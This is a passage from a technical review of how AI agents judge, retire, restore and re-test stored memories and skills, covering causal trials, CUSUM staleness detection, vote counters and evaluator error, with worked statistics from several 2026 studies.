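| Review all dependent evidence | 3.3% | 88.1% | 49.2% |
| GovMem | 3.2% | 44.8% | 69.2% |

GovMem's 3.2% error rate reflects one mistake in 31 promotions. That mistake occurred among the 35 candidates held out for testing. GovMem promoted only 9 of those, so its error rate there was 11.1%, with an interval from 0 to 37.5%. Sending all dependent evidence for review was about as safe and left people with less work. Qi and colleagues acknowledge this and present GovMem as a diagnostic tool rather than an efficient way to write memories.

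The results were worse on traces from two public coding agents. Reviewers examined 133 candidates, including 72 that GovMem's policy had promoted and 11 that had passed a separate verification check. They rejected 114, left 19 for further review and found none safe to promote automatically. All 11 "verified" candidates failed, and their supposed verification was usually standard test output, a file listing or the agent's own account of its debugging.

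The researchers chose these 133 candidates because they were suspicious or borderline, so the result doesn't mean that every lesson from a coding agent is unsafe. The two reviewers also gave the same label only 58.6% of the time before they resolved their differences. But they mostly disagreed about whether to reject a candidate or review it further, and they never both wanted to promote the same candidate.

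### Memories that the agent never retrieves

A memory that the agent never retrieves has no record. In *Causal Memory Policy*, Behnam and Wang (2026) found that ordinary retrieval missed 54% of the memories an agent needed to answer questions on LongMemEval and 67% on LoCoMo, two benchmarks of long conversations.

Deleting such a memory and rerunning the task doesn't measure its value, because the model reads the same text either way. The measured effect is zero, just as it is for a useless memory. When the researchers randomly removed memories from the store, the retrieved text stayed the same 52.2% of the time. Evicting memories based on the resulting estimates was no better than chance.

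Their solution is to reserve a few places in the model's context for randomly chosen memories, and to balance the draws so that each memory appears about equally often. With two places, 32 memories and 90 steps, every memory appears five or six times, whereas with independent draws about a third would appear fewer than five times. This raised the chance that a needed memory scored higher than an unneeded one from 54% to 66%. The two methods did equally well among memories that ordinary retrieval already found, so the gain came from including the memories it missed.

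An accuracy of 66% is still too low for permanent deletion. When Behnam and Wang estimated a memory's value for one question, accuracy rose to 78%, but no way of averaging over past questions predicted the memory's value for new ones. A controlled comparison can show that a memory helped on the tasks in the trial, but the owner still has to assume that future tasks will be similar.

### How TrackRL runs its trials

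TrackRL, the system in *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, runs controlled comparisons while it trains a model. The training method already has the model attempt each task eight times and reinforces the attempts that did better than the group average. TrackRL uses these repeated attempts as a randomized trial:

1. It selects the skills that seem most relevant and useful, up to three for planning the task and up to three for each action.
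2. For each selected skill, it flips a coin to decide whether the model sees that skill during the attempt. It also reserves one attempt without planning skills and one without action skills.
3. It subtracts the success rate of the attempts without the skill from that of the attempts with it. If 3 of 4 attempts succeed with the skill and 1 of 4 without, the result is +0.50.
4. It averages these differences across tasks. Each has a weight of $n^+n^-/(n^++n^-)$, where $n^+$ and $n^-$ are the numbers of attempts with and without the skill. A four-four split has a weight of 2, and a one-seven split has 0.875. Older comparisons lose 2% of their weight at each training step, because the model keeps changing.
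5. It calculates a standard error from how much the differences vary between tasks.
6. It protects the skill from removal until it has at least 10 comparisons.
7. After that, it permanently removes the skill as harmful if its average effect plus two standard errors is below zero.

Comparing attempts at the same task controls for difficulty, and the separate coin flips control for hitchhikers and help with duplicates. Suppose two skills contain the same advice, and either one raises the success rate from 40% to 80%. Leaving out one at a time shows no effect because the other is still there, so a careless system might remove both. With separate coin flips, each skill shows an average effect of 20 percentage points, because the other is absent half the time.

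As an example of the removal rule, suppose a skill lowers success by 15 points on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.30. With equal weights and no fading, the standard error after $G$ comparisons is $0.30/\sqrt{G}$. After 10 comparisons it is 0.095, and the upper bound is $-0.15 + 0.19 = +0.04$, so TrackRL keeps the skill. After 20 comparisons the upper bound is −0.016, so TrackRL removes the skill.

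Ten comparisons can involve up to 80 attempts, so this minimum is much stricter than a minimum of ten retrievals, but the estimates are still noisy. For tasks that succeed about half the time, the difference in success rate between four attempts with a skill and four without it has a standard deviation of about 0.35, so the average of ten comparisons has a standard error of 0.11. At that point, TrackRL would usually remove a skill as harmful only if it appeared to lower success by more than 22 percentage points.

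The minimum number of comparisons matters more when the library is full. If it has more than 300 skills of one type, TrackRL evicts those with at least ten comparisons and an average effect of zero or less, starting with the lowest. This rule ignores the standard error, and it accounted for most of the skills removed in the main run. A skill that really raises success by 5 points has about a one in three chance of averaging zero or less after ten comparisons.

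TrackRL also checks skills after every training step with a fixed margin of two standard errors, so the risk of wrongly removing a skill as harmful grows with repeated checks. Such a removal is hard to undo because the system rejects close copies of the removed skill.

On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with TrackRL succeeded 78.1% of the time in familiar room layouts. With the same model writing the skills, two competing systems, SkillRL and D2Skill, reached 62.1% and 57.0%. Training without skills gave 58.6%. The TrackRL model still succeeded 72.7% of the time when the researchers took its skills away.

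With a model that had first learned from demonstrations, the lead was much smaller, at 98.4% compared with 96.9% for D2Skill, a difference of two games out of 128. On AppWorld's standard tasks, the original model solved 23.2% with TrackRL, 20.8% with SkillRL and 15.5% after training without skills.

The researchers also tested two reduced versions of TrackRL on ALFWorld. One included or withheld all retrieved skills together, so it couldn't measure them individually, and success fell from 78.1% to 61.7%. The other never removed skills, and success fell to 71.9%, and to 53.1% when the model had to work without skills. These results support both measuring skills individually and removing some of them. But no experiment dropped the protected period or changed the minimum of ten, so it's unclear how much either contributes.

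### Two reasons for a gain of zero

Even a perfect measurement of $u$ doesn't show what to do with a skill when $u$ is zero. The model may have mastered the task and no longer need the skill, or the task may be too hard for the model even with the skill. In *Beyond Gain*, Wang and colleagues call the skill "internalized" in the first case and "uncovered" in the second.

| State | Score without the skill | Score with the skill | What to do |
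|---|---|---|---|
| The skill works | Low | High | Keep it |
| Internalized | High | High | Retire it for this model |
| Uncovered | Low | Low | Repair it, or keep it for other models |

Wang and colleagues cite an evaluation of 49 public software engineering skills in which 39 produced no gain. For 24 of these, the model passed every task with and without the skill. For the other 15, it had the same pass rate, below 100%, either way.

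A system that looks only at the difference between success rates with and without a skill can't distinguish these cases, however many runs it collects. Suppose a model passes one task 95% of the time with or without one skill, and another task 5% of the time with or without a different skill. Both measured differences approach zero as the number of runs grows. Wang and colleagues prove this for any rule based on a quantity that is zero whenever the two success rates are equal, including the logarithm of their ratio.

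More runs do reduce a different error, which is overlooking a skill that helps. If a skill raises the pass rate from 0 to 20%, three runs with it have a 51% chance of all failing, which would make the skill appear to have no effect. With 20 runs, that chance falls to about 1%.

Wang and colleagues tested a published rule that retires a skill when its measured gain is within 10 points of zero. With one task for each of 844 skills, the rule retired 61.3% of the internalized skills but also 57.5% of the uncovered ones. They propose instead retiring a skill when the model scores at least 80% without it. This retired 77.1% of the internalized skills and none of the uncovered ones.

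The zero is true by definition, because a skill counts as uncovered only if the model scores below 40% without it. A fairer test used one task to determine a skill's state and another to decide whether to retire it. In that test, the gain rule retired 45% of uncovered skills and the new rule retired 14%, although the comparison involved only 29 decisions. The gain rule retired only 7% when it also required the model to score at least 70% with the skill. So the gain is still useful if the system also considers the scores used to calculate it.

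A high score without the skill can also mean that the test task was too easy. Wang and colleagues therefore trust a high score only if the skill helps at least one other model on the same task. Nearly half of the scores at or above 80% failed this check.

It's less clear how much the distinction matters in practice. On SkillsBench, a public benchmark, the gain rule retired 31 skills. For 28 of them, no test run had passed in full, with or without the skill, though partial scores showed that these 28 still helped somewhat. Deleting all 31 lowered the average reward by only 0.6 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 3.1, and the proposed rule caused no detectable loss either. The benchmark can detect large losses, since deleting every skill lowered the average reward by 19.1 points.

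Retiring an uncovered skill does the most harm in a shared library, where another model may need it or someone might repair it. For a single agent with limited space, suppressing a memory that isn't helping may be reasonable whatever the cause. TrackRL still distinguishes between causes because it has the data to do so. It retires a planning skill as internalized only if the skill has no positive effect and the model reliably succeeds without it.

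### Testing a lesson before storing it

A system can also run the comparison before a memory enters the store. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, test each proposed lesson on 40 tasks, with and without the lesson. The lesson should help on eight of these tasks, another 16 are chosen to expose cases where it might mislead, and the agent already solves the remaining 16. To pass, a lesson must raise the average score on the first group by at least 3 points, fail on no more than 5% of the second, and lower the average score on the third by no more than 1 point. If a useful lesson fails because it is too broad, the system can narrow it once and test it again.

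In one run, the system stored 104 of 380 proposed lessons. Another 101 helped enough to qualify but failed the safety tests. Across the experiments, 3.6% of stored lessons were harmful, compared with 10.6% when Tang and colleagues left out the tasks designed to expose errors.

A lesson can meet the 5% limit even if its true failure rate is much higher. With 16 tasks, one failure is 6.25%, so a lesson has to pass all of them. But a lesson that would mislead the agent on 17% of such tasks has a 5% chance of passing all 16. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence would take 59 tasks without a failure. The researchers also derive a stricter test that allows for this uncertainty, but their main rule uses the observed rates.

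### When comparisons are worth the cost

Trials can lower performance, and they take computing time. If a good memory prevents one failure in every five uses, withholding it 50 times causes about 10 extra failures. Spreading those 50 over more tasks doesn't reduce the failures. Withholding the memory in half of 100 uses or a tenth of 500 causes the same number, with similar precision (standard errors of about 0.10 and 0.07). If the memory is harmful, withholding it prevents failures.

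Smaller effects take more runs to detect. For tasks that succeed about half the time, an effect of 20 points is twice its standard error after 50 runs with the memory and 50 without. An effect of 10 points needs 200 of each to reach the same ratio. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that useful memories raised an agent's task score by 0.307 on average, while harmful ones lowered it by 0.033. Detecting a drop that small in a pass rate would take more than 1,800 runs of each kind. Comparing attempts at the same task can reduce these numbers, because differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out.

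Testing before storage also takes many runs for each lesson stored, because most candidates are never stored. If each task is run once with the lesson and once without, Tang and colleagues' system needs 80 runs per candidate, or about 290 for each lesson it stored in the experiment above. They found that even more exhaustive checking used far more resources and brought little further improvement.

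Whether a trial is worth running depends mostly on how often the agent will use the memory afterward. Suppose one memory in ten is harmful and causes one failure in every five uses, and a trial takes 50 extra runs per memory. If the agent will use each memory 1,000 more times, trials prevent at most 20 failures per memory on average, so a trial can be worthwhile if preventing one failure is worth more than 2.5 runs. If the agent will use each memory only 20 more times, preventing one failure would have to be worth more than 125 runs.

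Trials add the least work when the agent repeats tasks anyway. TrackRL needs no extra attempts because its training method already makes eight per task. Trials are also practical when an automated test can check the result and the task has no lasting effects, as with code in an isolated test environment. The agent can then run the version without the memory in the background, so users don't receive worse answers. But it can't send the same payment twice, and nobody should withhold a safety instruction from a live system as a test.

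An owner with a limited budget can use the logged counts to choose which memories to test. A poor record would trigger a trial instead of retirement, which protects useful memories that come up only on hard tasks. Some trials should also go to memories with excellent records, because a memory that contributes nothing can have an equally good record if the agent retrieves it alongside a useful one. For a memory that the agent uses twice a year, the owner will usually learn more by reading it than by running a trial.

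## How quickly to react when memories go stale

A memory is stale if it was right when the agent stored it but has since become wrong in some or all cases. The agent can be slow to retire a stale memory that has a long record of success.

### How past success delays retirement

Suppose a memory has succeeded in all of its 100 uses, and the system retires memories with a lifetime success rate below 0.40. If the memory then goes stale and fails every time, its success rate after $f$ failures is $100/(100+f)$, which drops below 0.40 only at the 151st failure. If it still succeeds a quarter of the time, the system takes about 400 more uses to retire it.

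For a memory with $s$ successes in $n$ uses before the change, a threshold $\theta$ and a new success rate $p$, the delay is roughly

$$\frac{s-\theta n}{\theta-p}.$$

The numerator grows with the length of a good record, so the memories the agent has relied on most take the longest to retire. The denominator shrinks as $p$ approaches the threshold, so the delay also grows. At a new success rate of 0.35, the delay in the example is about 1,200 uses, and above 0.40 the agent will usually never retire the memory.

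Simsek's fifth experiment, which had 20 short texts, included a stale memory with facts about Czechoslovakia from before the country split in 1993. In the first 100 episodes, 60% of the tasks were geography questions for which this memory was correct. After that, 30% of the tasks were questions about the split, for which it was wrong.

The stale memory's success rate peaked at about 0.97. Simsek reports that it fell below 0.40 near episode 300, about 200 episodes after the change, although the paper's results table lists it at about 0.40 at episode 500. By episode 3,000 it was 0.17, while the other three tracked memories were between 0.73 and 0.77. So a plain success rate can identify a stale memory when the agent retrieves real text by similarity.

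The change came early, which helped. If the agent retrieved the memory only for geography questions, it had used the memory about 60 times before the change, and the memory then needed about 86 straight failures, which would take around 285 episodes. If the change had come at episode 1,000, the memory would have needed about 2,850 more episodes, and the experiment would have ended first.

### Windows and discounts

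One fix is to give old results less influence. A system can do this with a window, which counts only the most recent results. If the window is 10 results long, a memory that starts to fail every time drops below 0.40 after 7 failures, even if it had 1,000 successes before that.

With discounting, the system multiplies both of a memory's counts by a fixed factor, such as 0.9, before it adds each new result. A result from $k$ uses ago then has weight $0.9^k$. The table shows how long a memory takes to drop below 0.40 after a long perfect record. The bottom row is the lifetime record from the first example.

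| Discount per use | Limit on total weight | Delay if it always fails | Delay if it succeeds a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 9 uses | 16 uses |
| 0.95 | 20 | 18 uses | 32 uses |
| 0.99 | 100 | 92 uses | 161 uses |
| None, after 100 successes | No limit | 151 uses | about 400 uses |

Discounting can conflict with a minimum count. The total weight of a record is $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots$, where $\gamma$ is the discount, and it always stays below $1/(1-\gamma)$. For a discount of 0.9, that limit is 10. If a developer added this discount to Simsek's rule, which requires a total of at least 10, every memory would stay "uncertain" forever and the system would never retire anything. As before, applying the minimum to the undiscounted number of retrievals solves the problem.

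Windows and discounts also discard the evidence that protects good memories. If the 10-retrieval rule uses the lifetime record, it has a 2.9% chance of ever retiring a memory that succeeds 70% of the time. With a window of 10 results, each separate window has a 1.1% chance of dropping below 0.40. Checking only separate windows would wrongly retire this memory after about 940 uses on average, and the system will retire it sooner because it also checks overlapping windows.

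Any rule that can always react to a change will eventually retire a good memory by mistake, so it makes more sense to measure how many uses a good memory lasts on average before a false retirement than the chance that one ever happens. Simsek mentions a discounted version of Memory Worth for changing conditions but leaves it for future work, noting that this version would lose the convergence guarantee.

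### CUSUM

A developer who uses a window has to decide how much history to keep without knowing when the change will come. CUSUM (cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, doesn't require that choice.

Let $q_0$ be the failure rate of a healthy memory and $q_1$ that of a stale one. As in Wald's test, each result changes the evidence by the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

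- a failure adds $\ln(q_1/q_0)$, which is positive,
- a success adds $\ln\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}$, which is negative.

If we knew when the memory had changed, we would add up the results since then. Because we don't, CUSUM considers every possible starting point and uses the one that gives the largest sum. The system doesn't need to store the history to do this. If the sum so far is positive, it's worth including. If it is negative, starting afresh gives a larger total. So the score after the $n$-th result $x_n$ is

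$$S_n = \max(0,\ S_{n-1}+x_n),$$

and the system retires the memory when the score reaches a limit $h$. The floor at zero prevents past success from delaying retirement. A memory with 1,000 straight successes and one with 10 both have a score of zero, and the same run of failures will retire either.

Suppose healthy memories fail 5% of the time and stale ones 25%. A failure adds 1.61 to a memory's score and a success subtracts 0.24, so one failure outweighs almost seven successes. While the memory is healthy, its score falls by 0.14 per use on average and stays near zero. Once the memory is stale, its score rises by 0.225 per use on average and reaches the limit $h$ after about $h/0.225$ uses.

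A healthy memory's score can climb to the limit by chance. Each climb from zero is like a run of Wald's test, so it has at most an $e^{-h}$ chance of reaching the limit, and a false retirement takes at least $e^h$ uses on average. Raising the limit by 2.3 therefore makes false retirement about ten times rarer and adds only about ten uses to the delay. This tradeoff is much better than with a lifetime record, but it depends on having the right failure rates. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the system estimated from a memory's early results that it failed 1.3% of the time. At that rate, a false retirement would take about 20,000 checked results on average, but only 249 if the memory really failed 5% of the time.

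### Why equal votes are slow

Many systems simply add a vote for each success and subtract one for each failure. With a floor, this is also a CUSUM, in which a failure adds 1 and a success subtracts 1. But equal weights are right only if $q_1/q_0 = (1-q_0)/(1-q_1)$. When the stale memory is worse than the fresh one, this requires $q_1 = 1-q_0$.

Using equal votes therefore means assuming that a stale memory is wrong as often as a fresh one was right. If the fresh memory failed 5% of the time, the rule is designed for a stale memory that fails 95% of the time. Zhou and colleagues point out that a change in the facts often affects only some of the questions a memory answers.

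If the failure rate rises from 5% to 25%, successes still outnumber failures by three to one. An equal-vote score, which adds a point for each failure and subtracts one for each success, then falls by half a point per use on average, so the system retires the stale memory only after an unlucky run of failures. The table compares how long each rule takes to retire a stale memory when both are about equally unlikely to retire a healthy one.

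| Average uses before a false retirement | Delay with equal votes | Delay when a failure counts as 7 successes |
|---|---|---|
| About 150,000 | 232 uses | 41 uses |
| About 3 million | 716 uses | 54 uses |

Making false retirement about 19 times rarer adds 13 uses to the delay with the better weighting, but triples the delay with equal votes. Equal votes work well when a change breaks a memory almost completely. With the settings in the first row, they would take only about 7 uses to retire a memory whose failure rate had risen to 75%.

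The difference was much smaller in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. They examined 217 cases in which a memory's failure rate rose from 7% to 33% on average. For that change, the theory recommends giving a failure the weight of 4.8 successes. The best weights they tried were 5 and 7, as expected, but equal votes needed only 1.2 to 1.5 times as many uses. The difference was probably smaller mainly because they allowed 1 to 10 false alarms per 10,000 uses, far more than in the table. The right weighting matters most to an owner who wants false retirements to be very rare.

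An owner who doesn't know how often a stale memory will fail can set $q_1$ to the smallest failure rate worth detecting. The system will then detect higher failure rates at least as quickly.

### Counters that bank credit

Two published agents judge memories by votes and don't limit how much credit a memory can build up. ExpeL, which extracts written insights from its past attempts, gives each new insight an importance of 2. It adds 1 for an upvote, subtracts 1 for a downvote, and deletes the insight when its importance reaches zero. The released code for ACE, the system in *Agentic Context Engineering*, flags an entry when its harmful count is at least as high as its helpful count.

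After 100 straight successes, an ExpeL insight has an importance of 102. If it then starts failing 75% of the time, it loses an average of half a point per use and survives for about 204 more uses. If it fails only 25% of the time, it gains an average of half a point per use, so ExpeL would probably never delete it, and neither would ACE's rule. Even an insight that failed 25% of the time from its first use would have an 89% chance of surviving forever under ExpeL's rule and a 50% chance under ACE's.

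One memory in Zhou and colleagues' question streams gave the Academy Awards for which a film's producer was nominated. It passed its first 90 checks. The researchers then changed the producers of a quarter of the relevant films. For example, they replaced Irwin Winkler with Eminem as the producer of *Goodfellas*, but the memory still gave Winkler's award. The memory failed 93 of its next 333 checks.

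| Rule | When it retired the memory | Stale answers given |
|---|---|---|
| ExpeL-style or ACE-style votes | Never | 894 |
| Equal votes with a floor | 152nd check | 374 |
| A failure counts as 7 successes, with a floor | 44th check | 103 |

To compare the rules more broadly, Zhou and colleagues took memories that one version of their certificate had trusted and replayed the same checked results under each rule. This gave them 156 stale episodes, each running from the edit that made a memory stale until its retirement or the end of the stream. They capped delays at 10,000 uses when averaging them. The third rule in the next table is a CUSUM that uses each memory's own estimated failure rate.

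| Rule | Still in service at the end | Average delay | Stale answers per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpeL-style | 50% | 4,069 uses | 1,359 |
| ACE-style | 47% | 3,949 uses | 1,346 |
| CUSUM | 2% | 67 uses | 38.5 |

The verifier checked only about one use in ten, so the CUSUM needed about seven checked results to retire a memory. Starting with no credit from the probation period also helped the counters.

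Most of the gap seems to come from accumulated credit rather than from the weight of each vote. The edits in these streams usually broke a memory badly, with average failure rates of 75% to 90% afterward. In a related comparison, equal votes with a floor needed 3.7 to 6.1 times as many uses as the CUSUM, whereas the counters in the table took about 60 times as long. A developer who uses vote counts could therefore get much of the benefit by adding a floor.

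The exact figures warrant caution for two reasons. First, the 156 episodes cover only 49 question types and three edit sequences, and the factor of 60 has an interval of about 45 to 87. Second, Zhou and colleagues gave each memory one vote per checked result, whereas in the original systems a language model casts the votes.

An owner who tracked only accuracy and model calls could easily miss the stale answers. In the full question streams, the counters gave 7 to 13.5 times as many stale answers as the certificate did without notice of edits. But the counters' accuracy was clearly lower on only one of the five models, and a combined score for errors and model calls showed no clear difference on any of them. The counters skipped probation, so they used memories for more questions, which made up for many of the stale answers.

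### Notices and their gaps

A system can react fastest to a change when it is notified of it. Zhou and colleagues recommend discarding a memory whenever the system learns of an edit that affects its answers, then testing a replacement. This eliminated stale answers when the system received notice of every edit. The table shows the results when it missed some notices.

| Edits announced | Stale answers per 10,000 queries, notices only | With CUSUM as well |
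|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 125 | 13 |
| 50% | 325 | 28 |
| None | 810 | 66 |

The system therefore needs a detector even if most changes come with a notice. The CUSUM detector cut stale answers by a factor of 9 to 12 whenever notices were missing.

### Programs that go out of date

The gap was larger in Zhou and colleagues' second experiment, where the memories were programs for 521 coding tasks. Some programs went out of date because the researchers revised a task, for example by asking for sorted output. Others broke because of unannounced changes to Python.

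The counters gave about 510 to 520 stale answers per 10,000 queries, compared with 10 for the certificate without notices. The ratio was between 35 and 73 on each of the five models. This is partly because the counters answered more queries from memory, but the ratio was still 36 when counting only answers from memory.

In 86% of the stale episodes, the program had never failed before the change. For such a program, even one failure is strong evidence that it has gone stale. The CUSUM retired the ones it detected after a median of 30 uses, or about three checks. The best rule with a single weight for all memories took 874 uses, because it required about 78 failures to avoid retiring healthy programs that fail occasionally. This supports estimating a failure rate for each memory, at least when the verifier is as reliable as it was here.

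### When the facts change only a little

The edits in the main question streams were artificial and large. Zhou and colleagues also built a stream from the real history of Wikidata, a public database of facts, between 1992 and 2016. It covered 72 types of question and updated the knowledge base one year at a time. In the median case, a year's changes affected 3.3% of the answers to a type of question, compared with 40% for the artificial edits.

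Under these conditions the counters were more accurate than the main certificates. The table shows averages for four models. The restart-only certificate restarts its tests after a notice but keeps already trusted memories until the CUSUM retires them.

| Policy | Accuracy | Model calls per query | Stale answers per 10,000 queries | Bad memories trusted per stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh reasoning only | 17.5% | 4.47 | 0 | 0 |
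| ExpeL-style counter | 39.1% | 3.39 | 241 | 149 |
| ACE-style counter | 39.1% | 3.52 | 238 | 207 |
| Restart-only certificate | 35.6% | 4.03 | 80.5 | 0.10 |
| Certificate that discards memories on notice | 33.7% | 4.22 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Certificate with no notices, only CUSUM | 38.4% | 3.84 | 99.5 | 0.03 |

The counters gave three times as many stale answers as the restart-only certificate, yet they were 3.5 percentage points more accurate and used fewer model calls. A memory that is wrong on about 3% of its questions is far better than fresh reasoning that is right 17.5% of the time. The certificate that discarded memories at every notice was the least accurate of the three because it threw away memories that were usually right. Probation has a similar drawback because it delays the use of good memories.

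Per 10,000 queries, the ExpeL-style counter gave about 160 more stale answers than the restart-only certificate, but about 510 fewer wrong answers of other kinds. The certificate is therefore preferable only if a stale answer does more than about three times as much harm as another wrong answer, and its extra model calls raise that threshold further.

The certificate that relied on its own CUSUM was only 0.7 points less accurate than the counters and gave fewer than half as many stale answers. A stale answer would have to be only about 1.5 times as harmful as another error for this certificate to be preferable. When the CUSUM raised an alarm about a memory on probation, the system replaced that memory with one based on current facts, while the restart-only version kept testing the old memory.

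The counters were still slow to retire memories that had become worse than fresh reasoning. In a replay of 70 such episodes, they left 84% in service at the end, compared with 37% for the CUSUM. Most of these episodes began in the final year, so there was little time to detect them. Excluding that year, the counters left 58% in service and the CUSUM left 4%.

These results also depend on the small models used, which reasoned so poorly from scratch that almost any memory helped them. A stronger model would gain less from untested memories, so the counters' advantage could shrink or disappear. Zhou and colleagues recommend counters only when changes are mild and stale answers do little harm.

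### Why rare memories may never earn trust

If the test restarts after every change, the agent has to gather enough evidence to trust a memory before the next change. This happens quickly for memories it uses often, but a rarely used memory may not get enough uses in time.

Suppose the system checks a share $p$ of a memory's uses and each check provides an average of $D$ units of evidence, measured as a log likelihood ratio. To trust the memory at an error rate of $\delta$, the system needs about $\ln(1/\delta)/D$ checks. If the memory is used in a share $\pi$ of all queries, collecting that many checks takes about $\ln(1/\delta)/(pD\pi)$ queries.

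If the facts change at random, at an average rate of $\nu$ per query, the share of the memory's queries that arrive late enough after the last change for the system to trust it is

$$e^{-\Theta/\pi}, \qquad \Theta = \frac{\nu\ln(1/\delta)}{pD}.$$

Zhou and colleagues call $\Theta$ the certification load. It rises when facts change more often or the owner demands a lower error rate, and falls when the system checks more uses or each check is more informative.

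In the earlier worked example, each check of a good memory adds 0.193 units of evidence, so the system needs about 15.5 checks to trust it at the 5% level. Suppose the system checks one use in ten and the relevant facts change once every 100,000 queries on average.

| How often the memory is relevant | Queries needed to earn trust | Share of its queries it can answer while trusted |
|---|---|---|
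| 1 query in 100 | 15,500 | 86% |
| 1 query in 1,000 | 155,000 | 21% |
| 1 query in 10,000 | 1.55 million | Almost none |

The facts behind the rarest memory will typically change about 15 times before the agent has enough evidence to judge it. A better test wouldn't help much, because Zhou and colleagues prove that, as the allowed error rate gets smaller, no safe method that judges each memory only by its own checked results can do better in the worst case.

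The same thing happened in the question streams. In one stream of 200,000 queries, the most popular type made up 26% of queries, and the system answered 99% of them from memory. Another type made up 0.15%, and its memory had received 8 of the 39 checks it needed when an edit cut its reliability from 100% to 73%. Across 30 streams with one model, Wald's test never led the system to trust a memory for any question type outside the 100 most popular.

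Checking every use instead of one in ten would help the rarest memory in the table more than accepting a higher error rate. Checking every use would raise the share of queries the memory can answer from almost none to 21%. Raising the accepted error rate from 5% to 20% would only roughly halve the number of checks needed, and the memory could still answer almost no queries.

### Checking the assumptions directly

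For rarely used memories, it may be better to check whether the facts have changed than to wait for failures. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillGuard, a system that does this for agent skills. SkillGuard reads a skill and lists what it assumes about its environment, such as a software version, a web address or a login method. It then decides which of these assumptions the skill depends on. For example, a version number is a requirement if it appears in an installation command but incidental if it appears in a comment. Finally, SkillGuard compares the requirements with current evidence, such as a public registry of software packages.

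That second step matters because values change constantly without breaking anything. Automated checks that skipped it raised false alarms in 40% of cases, while SkillGuard raised none in 599 cases where the skill still worked. When Fan and colleagues gave SkillGuard a list of known changes, it found 76% of the broken assumptions with the best language model they tried. It also helped with repairs. When a model was told which assumption had failed, it fixed 78% of skills in one attempt, compared with 10% when it was told only that the skill was out of date.

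A check like this doesn't require the agent to use the memory first, but SkillGuard can only check assumptions that someone has written down and that public evidence can confirm or refute. It would miss a change in a service's behavior if the address and version stayed the same, so the agent would still need outcome records to catch that.

### Letting a memory return

Some changes are temporary, so a trading rule that fails during a financial crisis may work again when markets calm down. Keeping an outdated rule in use causes mistakes, but an agent that deletes it has to relearn it when the old conditions return. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this the retention-forgetting dilemma in *Closing the Feedback Loop*.

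One forecasting agent deactivates failing rules but never deletes them. It also keeps a log of when each rule helped or hurt, so it can recognize conditions in which an old rule might be useful again. In tests on stock forecasting, the same accumulated experience greatly improved forecasts when the agent managed its rules this way, but made them worse than having no rules when it didn't.

A suppressed memory's record stops growing, so the system needs other evidence to decide when to restore it. Using the same threshold for both decisions could also make the system suppress and restore a memory repeatedly. For example, suppose a memory succeeds half the time and the system multiplies the weight of old results by 0.9 with each use. The memory's discounted success rate will typically vary by about 0.11 above or below 0.50, so it could keep crossing a threshold of 0.50.

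Yash, Roy and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Towards Reversible Forgetting*, propose a design called the Hysteretic Reversible Memory Controller. (Hysteresis means that the point for switching back differs from the point for switching off.) For each memory, it keeps a discounted score that combines its relevance to the current situation, usefulness and reliability, with deductions for staleness and harm. The controller works as follows:

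1. It suppresses an active memory after its score has stayed below a lower threshold for a set number of updates in a row.
2. It considers restoring the memory only after the score has stayed above a higher threshold for a set number of updates.
3. Before restoring it, the controller tests the memory in the background, without letting it affect the agent's actions. The memory has to improve the results by a minimum amount.
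4. If the memory stays suppressed for long enough, the controller can retire it permanently, but only with approval from its owner or under a set policy.

Suppose the score depends only on success or failure, with a discount of 0.9. A memory is suppressed after its score is below 0.40 for three updates in a row, and becomes eligible to return after its score is above 0.60 for three in a row. A memory with a long perfect record would take 11 straight failures to suppress, compared with 9 if one update below 0.40 were enough. If its score had fallen to zero, it would need 11 straight successes in background tests to become eligible to return.

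The background test supplies the missing evidence, but the system has to keep running memories that it isn't using. Testing every suppressed memory on every task would take a lot of compute, so the controller uses the score to choose which ones to test. It could miss a memory that has become useful again if the score doesn't rise when the old conditions return.

This proposal is untested. Yash and colleagues call its features "design hypotheses, not demonstrated advantages" and say that developers would have to calibrate the scores and thresholds for each use. They suggest a test in which an agent works in one environment, moves through two others and then returns to the first. The test would measure whether suppression helped in the two middle environments and whether the old memories became useful again when the agent returned.

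## When outcomes are misjudged, late or rare

The detectors in the last section had a reliable verifier that returned results immediately, but many agents don't have one. Another language model may label their outcomes, the true outcome may arrive weeks later, or the failure that matters may be so rare that the log contains no examples of it.

### How a lenient evaluator moves the score

Suppose an evaluator passes 90% of good results and also 30% of bad ones. If tasks really succeed 30% of the time when the agent uses a certain memory, the evaluator passes 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 48% of them. In general, let $p$ be the true success rate, $s$ the share of good results that the evaluator passes and $\ell$ the share of bad results that it passes. The memory's measured success rate settles at

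$$m = \ell + (s-\ell)\,p.$$

Unlike sampling error, this error doesn't shrink as results accumulate. More results only bring the measured rate closer to 0.48, which is above Simsek's retirement threshold of 0.40. The table shows the chance that the system retires this memory if it judges the memory once.

| Retrievals before judging | Accurate evaluator | Lenient evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 21% |
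| 100 | 98% | 4% |
| 1,000 | Almost certain | Almost never |

With this evaluator, a memory's long-run score falls below 0.40 only if its true success rate is under 17%. If the evaluator passed 40% of bad results, even a memory that always fails would have a long-run score of 0.40.

Overly strict evaluators cause the system to retire useful memories. If an evaluator rejects half of all good results and every bad one, a memory that succeeds 70% of the time gets a long-run score of only 0.35.

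An owner who knows $s$ and $\ell$ can undo the distortion by solving for $p$:

$$p = \frac{m-\ell}{s-\ell}.$$

Moving the threshold has the same effect. To retire memories with a true success rate below 0.40, the system would have to set the threshold at a measured success rate of 0.54.

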